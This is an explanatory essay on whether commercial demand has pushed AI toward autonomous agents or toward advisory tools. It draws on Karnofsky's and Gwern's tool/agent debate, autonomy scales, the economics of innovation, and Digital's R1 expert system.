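# Has commercial demand pushed AI toward autonomous agents or away from them?

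## The claim that markets pay only for tools, and the argument against it

A Tool AI produces information or a proposal, and a person decides whether to act on it. An Agent AI carries out the action it has selected, often over many steps toward a goal. For example, a program that lists flights is a tool, while one that picks a flight and pays for it is an agent. Only the tool has an approval step, where a person must accept the system's output before it takes effect. Removing that step for some class of decisions delegates those decisions to the machine.

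The distinction between tools and agents comes from debates about AI safety, where a system that only advises looks easier to control than one that acts. If buyers also preferred advice, the safer systems would be the more profitable ones, and companies would keep building them without much help from the law. Some writers have expected roughly this, while others think commercial demand sooner or later turns any useful advisory system into one that acts. The dispute is largely about economics, and some forty years of commercial experience bear on it, from the expert systems of the 1980s (programs that applied human specialists' rules to a narrow task) to the agent products that companies have sold since 2023.

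### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

The best-known version of the distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticised a research group that hoped to design advanced AI with safe goals. His second objection, which a reader reposted separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group assumed such an AI would be an agent.

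Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The software works out several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would also score well, while the agent executes A. If a programmer can separate the calculation from the step that follows, the same software can run as a tool or an agent, and Karnofsky thought nearly all modern software allowed this separation. IBM's Watson, for example, could answer aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* or display its top candidate answers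 with a score beside each.

On this account, the difference between a tool and an agent may be a single instruction. That makes it easy to build a tool by leaving the instruction out, but also easy to turn the tool into an agent by adding it. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who worried about AI risk, had made this point to Karnofsky a year earlier, warning that anyone could create a powerful agent by connecting a trivial "master" program to a question-answering system (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky replied that hooking Google Maps up to drive one's car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person."

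Karnofsky concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. One reason was that practically all software to date could run as a tool and usually did. It also seemed to him, though he was "not highly confident," that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any. His third reason, in the letters to Tallinn, is the closest he came to a claim about markets. Software that predicts and suggests, he wrote, is the kind "most useful to and safe for humans," and people wait until they are very confident it is safe before connecting such software to something that acts.

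This predicts that autonomy will follow trust, which is a much weaker claim than that markets will never want agents. Karnofsky gave the example of gathering new data, where developers might let the system skip particular steps of human review after experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. His answer to the worry about competition was weaker. When some people told him that rival teams would build agents to gain power quickly, he replied that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed," and that the remedy was security against such people. This addresses the reckless individual but not the ordinary company that finds, after some testing, that an agent earns more than a tool. By 2016 Karnofsky's own view had shifted somewhat. He wrote in *Three key issues I’ve changed my mind about* that he had once thought the tool-agent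 distinction a strong candidate for explaining why AI experts seemed unworried, but had changed his view after getting to know the field.

### The market claim in five premises

To get from Karnofsky's default picture to a forecast about commerce takes several further steps. The strong claim is that commercial demand pushes AI away from autonomy and will go on doing so. It needs five premises:

1. Buyers prefer advice to action. Given the choice, they pay for a system that informs them and keep the decision for themselves.
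2. Human approval costs buyers little, whether in time, in wages or in the quality of the result.
3. Investors do not fund autonomy ahead of customers. Where nobody is buying agents, nobody pays to develop them.
4. Research follows what sells, so laboratories put their effort into the kinds of AI that already have a market.
5. The first four premises continue to hold as AI improves.

This is a reconstruction, and few authors hold all five. Karnofsky's remarks commit him to something like the first two, but what he wrote about trust counts against the fifth.

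The first two premises concern the buyer and depend on each other, because a buyer who only mildly prefers advice will give it up once approval becomes burdensome. The third and fourth rule out agents being built without any buyer asking for them, either because investors bet on them or because researchers want to build them. The fifth says that the past pattern will continue. The strong claim is weakened if any premise is false, but the effect depends on which one. If only the third is false, companies will build agents and then struggle to sell them, whereas if the second is false, the agents will sell.

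### Gwern's argument for agents

The fullest case against the market claim is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay, since extended, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools commercially, and the economic part of the essay has three steps.

The argument begins with the time it takes a person to approve what an AI does. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how much a process speeds up when one of its steps gets faster. If a step takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, removing it makes the whole process 1/(1 − *h*) times as fast. When approval takes 10% of the time, removing the person is hardly worthwhile, because the process speeds up by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 11%. (Gwern gives the figure as 10%, which is strictly the time saved.) When approval takes half of the time, the factor is 1/0.5, so a rival that doesn't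 require approval runs twice as fast.

The fraction of time spent on human approval also changes as AI improves. Suppose a person needs one minute to approve each decision and the machine's work takes nine minutes at first. Approval then takes a tenth of the total time, and that fraction grows as the machine gets faster. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any others.

| Machine's time | Approval time | Approval as share of total | Speed-up from removing approval |
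|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 50% | 2 times |
| 6 seconds | 1 minute | 91% | 11 times |
| 0.6 seconds | 1 minute | 99% | 101 times |

Between the first row and the last, the machine gets faster while the person's speed stays the same. The argument therefore threatens the fifth premise as well as the second, because human approval that is a minor drawback today may become a major one once the software around it is fast. Tallinn had seen the same pressure in 2011, when he asked Karnofsky in their letters whether competing groups wouldn't try to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but thought it hardly mattered, because whoever first switched on such a system would probably have won already. That may be a reasonable answer for a race for world domination, but it doesn't address a market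 in which many firms sell similar products for years.

Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law applies only to steps that must happen one after another, a limit he does not discuss. A firm with a queue of unrelated decisions can hire ten reviewers and clear the queue ten times as fast, so its problem is the wage bill. Hiring does not shorten the time a reviewer needs for any single decision. The bottleneck is therefore severe where seconds matter, as in high-frequency trading. Elsewhere it is a labour cost, which a buyer may or may not find worth paying.

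Gwern adds that the person may make the results worse as well as slower. The best evidence for this is "advanced chess," in which humans play with computer assistance. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the late 1990s and early 2000s the program did most of the work, and the players chose among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the human role shrank to preparing openings. People who mostly accept a machine's suggestions also lose the skill to judge them, as happens to drivers who follow satellite navigation. Gwern suspects something similar of airline pilots but says only that their net contribution to safety is unclear. The chess evidence is stronger, but chess is a favourable case for the argument because everyone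 agrees on what counts as winning and a bad move harms nobody outside the game.

The second step in the argument is that buyers want outcomes. Gwern writes that people want to be at their destination without having driven, rather than to be given directions, and that they want the money from a trade rather than excellent advice on which share to hold for a few microseconds. On this view, people accept advice only while nothing better is on offer, and the first premise rests on mistaking that acceptance for a preference. This seems right for many purchases. But wanting an outcome doesn't determine how much risk a buyer will accept to get it. A buyer may keep the decision to avoid worse outcomes, even when deciding is a chore.

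In the third step, Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can do whatever a tool can. An agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate, in which case it behaves exactly like a tool. The best agent therefore does at least as well as the best tool, and does better where acting helps. Gwern makes this conditional on the agent having enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

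The argument depends mostly on those conditions. Adding options helps only if whoever is choosing can tell which one is best, even though the best option on the longer list is at least as good as the best on the shorter one. Suppose an agent has one extra action available, which it estimates will gain $10 but which would actually lose $100. It will take the action and end up worse off than a tool that lacked the option. A tool with the same faulty estimate would have shown its proposal to a person, who might have caught the error.

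The proof leaves out the cost of errors, and a little arithmetic puts it back. Let *q* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *k* the cost of reviewing one decision. Ignoring the good proposals that a reviewer wrongly rejects, approval is worth keeping when

*q* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

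If a review costs $2, the system errs 1% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, review breaks even when a mistake costs $250. A firm should keep the reviewer if its typical mistake costs more than that, and otherwise let the system act alone. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to $2,500, so better AI does favour delegation, as Gwern expects. Deskilling also favours delegation, because at the original error rate a bored reviewer who catches only 10% of errors is worth $2 only when a mistake costs more than $2,000. But no plausible improvement removes the case for approval where a single error could cost many millions.

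Gwern concedes much of this in passing. The essay's economic conclusion is that buyers will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse." Gwern also lists things that "may slow or stop" adoption, including regulation, fear of rare disasters, and failures that strike many systems at once, but insists that the pressure toward agents will always be there. This position is more modest than the title suggests, and harder to refute because Gwern does not say how much worse "considerably" is.

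Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own actions learns more efficiently. In active learning, for example, a program picks which examples a person will label. On a toy problem that Gwern cites, this reduces the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about ten labels instead of a thousand, ignoring constants. Gwern counts many other choices as actions too, including which part of an image to examine closely and how long to go on computing. These advantages are real, but most of them do not depend on removing the approval step. A program that selected its own training scans and then shows a radiologist a probable diagnosis is still a Tool AI. The argument shows that good tools will make many choices internally, but it gives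 a buyer little reason to let the finished product act without approval.

Gwern also disputes the Google Maps example. Google wants traffic and advertising revenue, constantly tests variations of the product on its users, and learns from where they then drive. Gwern suggests this makes Maps a "secret agent" with an opaque goal. Maps remains a tool for the driver, who can still refuse the route. But nobody approves each choice of what to display, so the same product can look like a tool or an agent depending on whose decision one examines.

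### Positions in between

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler starts from the same observation as Gwern, that people value AI for what it gets done, but draws a different conclusion. He mainly argues against the belief that competition must end in AGI agents, by which he means single, general systems that improve themselves and pursue goals in the world. He argues that customers and armies need services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that they care about the scope, quality, reliability and cost of each one. No single service requires every ability at once, and meeting demand for new services requires only a general capacity to develop them, which increasingly automated research could supply. A single all-purpose agent would add risk and difficulty without adding a service that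 anyone lacked.

Drexler objects to agents with open-ended goals but accepts autonomy in a bounded task. A self-driving car acts without approval for each turn of the wheel, and he counts "stable agent services" among the things AI should provide. Gwern's reading list is therefore not quite accurate when it sums up the report as a case that narrow tool AI will win out economically. Drexler also doubts that commerce is the only force at work. Scientific curiosity and "long-standing aspirations" will encourage people to build AGI agents whatever their practical value, and he thinks it likely that someone will succeed unless others actively prevent it. Agents might therefore appear without a commercial reason for them, which is a problem for the third and fourth premises.

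Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. Tactical decisions are fast and bounded, as in missile guidance or financial trading. The machine's advantage in speed and quality can decide who wins in these areas, and competition will drive people to hand over control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less urgency, and people dispute the criteria for making them well. Drexler argues that people can use the machine's competence in strategic decisions without giving up control, because a system that can make excellent decisions "can suggest excellent options." Choosing can still be quick, since a hurried executive can scan a menu of good proposals and pick one by instinct. Human choice of a strategy also does not prevent a quick response to events. American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, and the resulting plans still provide for an immediate counterstrike.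 As people hand over higher-level decisions, the risk grows and the benefit shrinks, so Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone removes them by force.

On this view, the second of the five premises is false for tactical decisions but holds for strategic ones, even when the AI is far better than any person. This is consistent with the chess evidence, in which human players choosing among excellent options made things worse. Chess has a single agreed criterion, and once the program applies it better than the player, the player has nothing to add. Drexler's argument is strongest for decisions such as whether to leave a country or close a factory, where a board has to decide what it wants as well as how to get it.

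The distinction between tactics and strategy is less useful for the large middle ground of routine business. A refund request or a change to a few lines of software doesn't need a decision within milliseconds, and it isn't a question of strategy either. A person could easily approve any one of them, but there may be ten thousand a day. Whether a business has people approve them then depends on how much review and mistakes cost, which can't be inferred from the distinction.

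In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that the mathematics of rational choice does not require a very intelligent AI to pursue goals. A programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching for the ones whose consequences best serve a goal. (An Agent AI in the sense used here therefore need not be goal-directed, though the two often go together.) Shah still thinks it quite likely that a superintelligent system would be goal-directed by default, "because of economic efficiency arguments." People build AI to get things they want, and when the system is more capable than its operator, the operator gains by leaving most decisions to it.

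In the discussion of the essay, Shah added that a system's chance of causing a catastrophe makes it less economically efficient. People might still build it because they underestimate the danger or are racing one another. Shah hoped to persuade the relevant actors that the danger was significant, in which case safer designs would not need to perform as well to compete.

The caveat counts costs correctly for society as a whole, but a single firm may count them differently. Suppose a product has a one in ten thousand chance each year of destroying $10 billion worth of other people's property. The expected cost is $1 million a year. A company worth $500 million cannot lose more than that, so its own expected cost is at most $50,000 a year, and a product that saves it $200,000 a year in reviewers' wages looks profitable.

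## How to grade autonomy and recognise commercial demand

Autonomy is how much a system does, and how freely, before a person must approve its work or can correct it. Commercial demand is what buyers pay for, or what firms adopt to raise profit. Both terms are easy to define too broadly. Buyers chose autonomous agents more than a century ago if thermostats count, and demand explains every product ever sold if the only evidence it requires is that somebody wanted the product. Testing whether demand has pushed AI toward or away from autonomous agents therefore requires a way to grade systems' autonomy and a way to distinguish demand from the other reasons products get made.

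### Scales of automation

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate remote vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot of the time could do unfamiliar jobs there by itself. Thomas Sheridan's laboratory at MIT worked on a compromise called supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short stretches while a person gives orders, watches and steps in. One of its systems let an operator store the steps for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm repeated the turn. The operator started the routine with one button and could stop it with another.

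Sheridan and Verplank ranked the ways a person and a computer can divide work in ten levels. At the lowest, the person makes every decision. Over the next few, the computer lists options, narrows them down and recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. Level 6 is the first that doesn't require approval, and the computer goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 upward the computer acts first and, depending on the level, reports afterwards always, only when the person asks, or only when its own rules call for it.

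Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the list. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens refined it by separating four jobs a machine can do: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each job to a different degree, so a radiologist's program may do the first two without human help and still be a tool.

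These scales suit an operator who already knows which job needs doing, but users of newer software often supply only a goal. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. It can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), it affects the world without a person in between (directness of impact), it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period (long-term planning). In their example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types queries, picks papers, follows up references and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic, but the user then has no say in which papers count as relevant.

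Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade systems by what the user still has to do. They imagine asking an agent, with the same model and tools at every level, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. At level 2 the user and agent divide the work as collaborators, and the user can take over any part. At level 3 the agent plans and does the research but consults the user about direction and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it hits an obstacle such as a login page or needs consent for an action. At level 5 the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

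Other schemes build on this work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is for companies that create agents for their own use, adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for programming work and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The same number can mean different things in different schemes, so a vendor's promise of "level 3 autonomy" means little unless the vendor names the scale. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, includes one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, while in Feng and colleagues' scheme the user is the consultant, at level 3.

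### Five questions to ask of any system

The schemes overlap enough to boil down to five questions:

1. Does the system's output take effect without a person's approval?
2. How many actions does it take between one human check and the next?
3. How broad is its goal, and how freely can it choose the means?
4. Can a person undo what it has done?
5. Did it learn its behaviour from outcomes, or did someone write that behaviour by hand?

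Approval separates Tool AI from Agent AI. It corresponds to the step between levels 5 and 6 on the undersea scale and to Chan and colleagues' directness of impact. The approval has to come from a person. Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, which makes sense for their purpose, but this means an agent could be graded at the approver level even if no person approves anything.

The number of actions between checks matters because errors accumulate. If each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of ten actions is free of errors about 90% of the time, but a run of a hundred only about 37%. Approving a plan at the start also doesn't amount to approving each action that follows, since the agent may meet circumstances the plan did not cover.

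Goals range from holding a room at 20 degrees to running a business. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) repeats an example of a broad goal, in which an AI receives $100,000 to set up a web store and has to earn $1 million. Nobody could list in advance the actions this might involve. Chan and colleagues' underspecification describes a system's freedom to choose its means, and how much that freedom matters depends on how broad the goal is. A system that can choose among a million routes to one address still has a narrow job.

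The published scales cover less about whether a person can undo an action, although Feng and colleagues' approver does sign off on "consequential" ones. Reversibility belongs in the list because autonomy depends on when a person can correct the system as well as on when one must approve its actions. In the approval calculation, an easy reversal reduces *L*, the loss from an error that gets through, and so weakens the case for a reviewer. A bank that can reverse a mistaken transfer for up to a day has less reason to check each transfer beforehand.

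The question about learning is the least obvious. A programmer who writes a rule by hand has in effect approved a whole class of actions in advance, but nobody may have read the rule that a system learns from outcomes. Chan and colleagues cite a similar idea from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. Many systems fall in between, because they learn from examples that people have labelled but never from the results of their own actions.

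Four familiar systems show how far the answers can diverge.

| | Thermostat | Google Maps | Spam filter | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect without approval? | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the settings |
| Actions between checks | Thousands in a winter | None on the road | All mail since the user last looked | From one to hundreds |
| Goal and means | One temperature; heating on or off | One destination; many routes | Sort the mail; two folders | Any programming task; any command within its permissions |
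| Can a person undo it? | Yes | The driver can ignore the route | Yes, if someone notices in time | Edits usually; deleted data or sent messages often not |
| Learned or written? | Written or built in | Both | Learned, mostly from labelled messages | Learned, partly from outcomes such as passing tests |

Judged by how little approval it needs and how long it runs, the thermostat is far more autonomous than Google Maps, although Maps performs the harder calculation. Nobody worries about the thermostat because its goal is narrow and it can do very few things. The spam filter makes thousands of small decisions that users can nearly always reverse, but someone who finds a job offer in the spam folder a month late may have lost the job. The coding agent's product name tells us almost nothing about how autonomous it is. One company may require a programmer to confirm every command, while another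 lets the same agent work overnight and reads the result in the morning. To find out whether customers have bought an agent, we therefore need to know how they configured it.

### What autonomy is not

A more capable AI system isn't necessarily more autonomous. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from the system's abilities and surroundings. An agent that scores well on every test has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs in the background all day without supervision. Capability and autonomy aren't fully separate, because reliability affects how much freedom is worth giving an agent. The test that Feng and colleagues propose can also confuse the two. An evaluator would run an agent alone, then add human help in stages until it passed a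 set of tasks, and grade its autonomy by the least help it needed. A weak agent that never stops to ask would fail alone and receive a low grade, even though its designer had given it complete freedom.

Automation is a broader idea than autonomy. *Automation* (2003), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A welding robot that makes the same weld ten thousand times meets this definition. Chan and colleagues describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because they work inside a factory and affect only the product they are making. On the five questions, such a robot runs for a long time without approval but has almost no choice of goal or means. The commercial success of industrial robots shows that firms will pay to remove human labour from a fixed routine, but it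 is much weaker evidence about whether they will let a machine decide what to do.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by having it try actions and adjusting it toward those that earn more reward. It doesn't determine how people use the trained system. Developers have used RL to make chatbots give answers that people rate highly, and a chatbot that only answers is a tool. Conversely, Chan and colleagues point out that a language model trained only to predict the next word can carry out tasks of many steps if programmers connect it to other software. Progress in RL is therefore some evidence of what developers can build, but not of what buyers have chosen to delegate.

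### What counts as demand

Economists have long argued over whether market demand or scientific progress drives new technology. By the late 1970s, several widely quoted studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed a number of these studies and judged their findings seriously flawed and in many cases invalid. Most of these studies had defined "demand factors" so broadly that the term included other kinds of influence.

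A 1969 study by Myers and Marquis shows how this happens. According to *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993), market factors were the main cause of 45% of the successful innovations in the study's sample, manufacturing factors of 30%, and technical opportunity of 21%. Myers and Marquis combined the market and manufacturing cases and classed three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. But a factory can find a cheaper way to make an existing product without any customer asking for it.

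Mowery and Rosenberg also complained that the studies confused demand with human wants, which have no limit. According to Chidamber and Kon, Mowery and Rosenberg set a stricter test, a demonstrable shift in the demand curve that a firm faces. The curve shows how much buyers would take at each price. Suppose 1,000 firms would buy a coding agent at $100 a month and 5,000 would buy it at $20. If cheaper computing lets the seller cut the price to $20, sales rise fivefold, but the curve hasn't moved because buyers value the product as before. The cause is on the supply side. If programmers' wages rise instead and 5,000 firms become willing to pay $100, the curve has shifted and demand has caused the rise in sales.

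The demand curve can also shift because engineers improved the product. If they make an agent more reliable, it attracts more buyers at the same price. AI changes quickly, so we need to establish what caused a shift as well as whether one occurred.

The length of the period studied can also change the answer. Chidamber and Kon describe a history of high-fructose corn syrup that drew on records from 1932 to 1972. The innovation grew out of medical research on cell metabolism. A study that began with the product's launch would have missed this, and the syrup could have looked like a plain case of demand because it was very profitable as a cheaper domestic substitute for sugar in American industry.

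Mowery and Rosenberg thought that both demand and supply were crucial, and later work mostly agrees. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, reject the picture of innovation as a smooth line from science to the market. *Pushes and Pulls* (2013), a history of the demand-pull model, says that researchers eventually absorbed that model into others with many factors. The balance can also change over a product's life. Kim and Lee studied the world market for DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, and found that technology push was stronger in the early stages and demand pull later. If AI agents follow the same course, their first years will look like technology push even if demand becomes the stronger force later.

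Separating invention from adoption also helps. According to AcaWiki's summary of Mowery and Rosenberg's article, much of this research examined how inventions reached the market, where one would expect demand to matter, and this need not explain how they arose. Buyers may decide which AI products spread without having much influence on which ones laboratories build.

### Autonomy that the state paid for

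Governments have paid for autonomous machines that had no commercial buyers. In a modest example, the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on supervisory control, according to a report by the US Navy's Naval Ocean Systems Center. A more famous example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972 with money from the Pentagon's research agency, which became DARPA. Shakey's software planned a sequence of moves for a task, such as moving a block to another room, and the robot carried them out. Shakey worked only in a few specially prepared rooms, but unlike factory robots of the period, it chose how to complete its task.

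In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a programme that spent about $1 billion on advanced computing and AI over the following decade. One demonstration project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled robot meant to drive itself across country. In 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at roughly three kilometres an hour. DARPA had chosen the project partly because driving would force progress in computer vision, and a slow vehicle with no buyers could still serve that purpose. The same programme paid for software to advise fighter pilots, so the state was funding both tools and agents, and was not choosing between them by profit.

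Public money of this kind makes later evidence harder to interpret. DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with its Grand Challenge races, which began in 2004, and companies that sell driverless rides today build on decades of research that passengers didn't fund. The fares are evidence of demand for the rides, but they don't show that demand created the technology. Armies also have reasons to want autonomy that don't depend on businesses buying agents. Chan and colleagues expect them to fear falling behind rivals whose weapons can act without waiting for human decisions.

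Technology push can also come from researchers. Chan and colleagues list scientific curiosity and prestige among the forces behind agents, and quote the RL pioneer Rich Sutton, who called creating beings far more intelligent than humans "a great and glorious goal." They add that agency may emerge without anyone designing it, when a model trained for another purpose learns to reason through a task step by step. The supply of agents can then grow before any buyer asks for one. They also expect demand, for cost reasons much like Gwern's, but such an argument is only a reason to expect sales, not a record of them.

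### What would show that demand did the steering

The most direct evidence would come from buyers choosing between two versions of the same AI, one that asks before acting and one that acts on its own, at similar quality and price. If they chose the one that asks, that would support the premise that buyers prefer advice. In practice, quality and price are rarely so similar. A polished chatbot may outsell an unreliable agent because it works better, and its sales then show little about whether people want to make the decisions themselves.

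The cost of switching has to be similar too, and Bryan explains why it often isn't. A worker can try a chatbot alone, but an agent that bargains with suppliers needs new rules about who may sign a contract and who is liable for it. Bryan's comparison is a farmer in 1885, who could replace a gas lamp with an electric light as soon as the wires reached the village. The tractor mattered far more for productivity but came later, because it needed new implements, skilled mechanics, larger farms and places to store the grain. Slow adoption of agents may therefore come from the cost of reorganising a firm. In that case, demand for agents is still weak now, but for a reason that may fade, and it doesn't show a lasting preference for advice.

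Changes to a single product over time avoid some of these problems, because the customers and their task stay roughly the same. When a vendor removes an approval step, or customers switch it off themselves, one can look at what happened just before and after. Customers who switch it off after months of good results are doing what Karnofsky predicted when he said autonomy would follow trust. Customers who leave, or insist on getting the step back, are showing a preference for control. If a regulator restores the step after an accident, that isn't evidence of what buyers prefer, because they did not make the choice. Customers' own choices are also better evidence than defaults, which many customers will never change.

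An approval step can also remain in the product after it has stopped working. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping," and note that an agent able to earn money after one easy approval is about as risky as an agent that needs none. Suppose reviewers reject one proposal in 50 during the first month and one in 5,000 a year later. The system may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A firm can find out which by inserting a few proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, the agent is in practice making the decisions, even if the product's settings still require approval.

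Sales are better evidence of demand than investment, which shows only what investors expect customers to want. Investors' money can also distort sales figures. If an agent costs $50 a month to run and the company uses investors' money to sell it for $20, its sales show that customers will pay $20, but nobody knows how many would pay $50. Renewals at a price that covers costs are stronger evidence than first purchases, since a firm may buy a new product once just to try it.

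The dates matter most in testing the premise that research follows what sells. Demand could have led laboratories to agents if they moved people and computing power there only after agents had begun to earn money. If they moved years earlier, they could at most have been responding to demand they expected.

### Survivors and labels

Successful products alone are a poor sample for judging the effect of commercial demand. Chidamber and Kon point out that it is nearly a tautology to find that the makers of successful products paid attention to users' needs, since a company that ignored those needs could hardly have succeeded. They add that managers cutting a research budget tend to drop the projects least likely to make money soon. An agent that needed five more years of work may therefore be cancelled before any customer can reject it. Project SAPPHO, a well-known 1970s study, tried to correct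 for this by pairing successes with failures. But it paired products that competed for the same market, so a new technology without a market could hardly enter the sample.

In AI the bias runs in both directions. Failed agents leave few traces, so the surviving tools look like the market's settled choice. But people tend to stop calling successful automation AI, and then stop noticing it. Lifts, engine controllers and spam filters all act without a user's approval. Karnofsky could easily see the tool as the normal case because he was thinking of programs with a screen and a user, which are the most likely to keep an approval step.

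The word "agent" on a product is no better guide to its autonomy. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agents, observes that the term has no widely accepted definition, and *Defining AI Agents* notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. When Feng and colleagues placed products on their scale, OpenAI's Operator, which could use a web browser for customers, reached only level 2. They took the name "copilot" to suggest level 1, but a vendor can give such a product the ability to act without renaming it. Inspecting the code is more reliable than going by the product's description. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the software that runs an agent for its possible impact and the oversight it allows, without running the agent. This would show whether an approval step exists, but not whether customers use it. A vendor's revenue from "agents" may therefore include a good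 deal of revenue from advice, while some of the actions its "assistants" are paid for may have been approved by nobody.

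## Do buyers prefer advice to action? Expert systems

Expert systems were the first AI programs that businesses adopted widely. They can help test the first premise, that buyers prefer advice to action, because the same program can either advise or act. Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s and early 1990s chose between the two many times, and a few published their choices.

### How a rule-based program reaches a conclusion

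*Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences* (Durkin, 1990) describes three main parts of an expert system. The knowledge base holds the specialists' rules, usually as if-then statements. The working memory holds the facts of the case, and the inference engine applies the rules to those facts. Durkin gives two rules for diagnosing a car: if the battery's voltage is below 10 volts, the battery is dead, and if the battery is dead, the car will not start. If the reading is 9 volts, the program applies the first rule, stores the conclusion that the battery is dead, and can then apply the second. A program can also work backwards, starting from a suspected fault and looking for evidence of it.

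Commercial systems had more detailed rules. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, which called it XCON. The program worked out how to fit together the parts of Digital's VAX-11 computers. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott translates one of its rules into English. If R1 is placing circuit boards in a cabinet, the next board is of a kind that connects terminals to the computer and has no panel space yet, and a rack of the right type has enough free slots for it, then R1 checks for panel space. On each cycle, the program found every rule whose conditions held and applied one of them, preferring more specific rules to more general ones. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

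Durkin lists a "recommendation with explanation" as the typical output of an expert system, whereas a conventional program gives a final answer. An expert system's rules don't require its output to be a recommendation. R1's diagrams were recommendations or instructions depending on what Digital's employees did with them.

### Configuring computers at Digital

Digital let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Some orders contained incompatible parts, and others lacked essential ones. Employees called technical editors checked each order and gave diagrams to the technicians who assembled the machine. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) reports that this step had become a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed. Even so, nobody at Digital would fund R1 until McDermott had built a working prototype at the university,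 using a programming language that the Pentagon's research agency had sponsored.

In October and November 1979, Digital tested whether R1 could replace its human experts. Six specialists checked the program's output on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest, and found 12 mistakes. Ten were in details finer than the human experts normally worked out. The specialists reported the errors after every ten orders, so the program improved during the test. They concluded that R1 would probably do the job better than people, whose attention lapses.

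Digital started using R1 regularly in January 1980, but a person still had to approve its work. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780, the first model R1 handled, became the program's "supervisor," who examined each diagram and gave the correct ones to the technicians. R1 was therefore a Tool AI, even though it did most of the editor's old job. Plant staff who checked its work filed problem reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. This disturbed the many people at Digital who had expected R1 to get at least 90% right.

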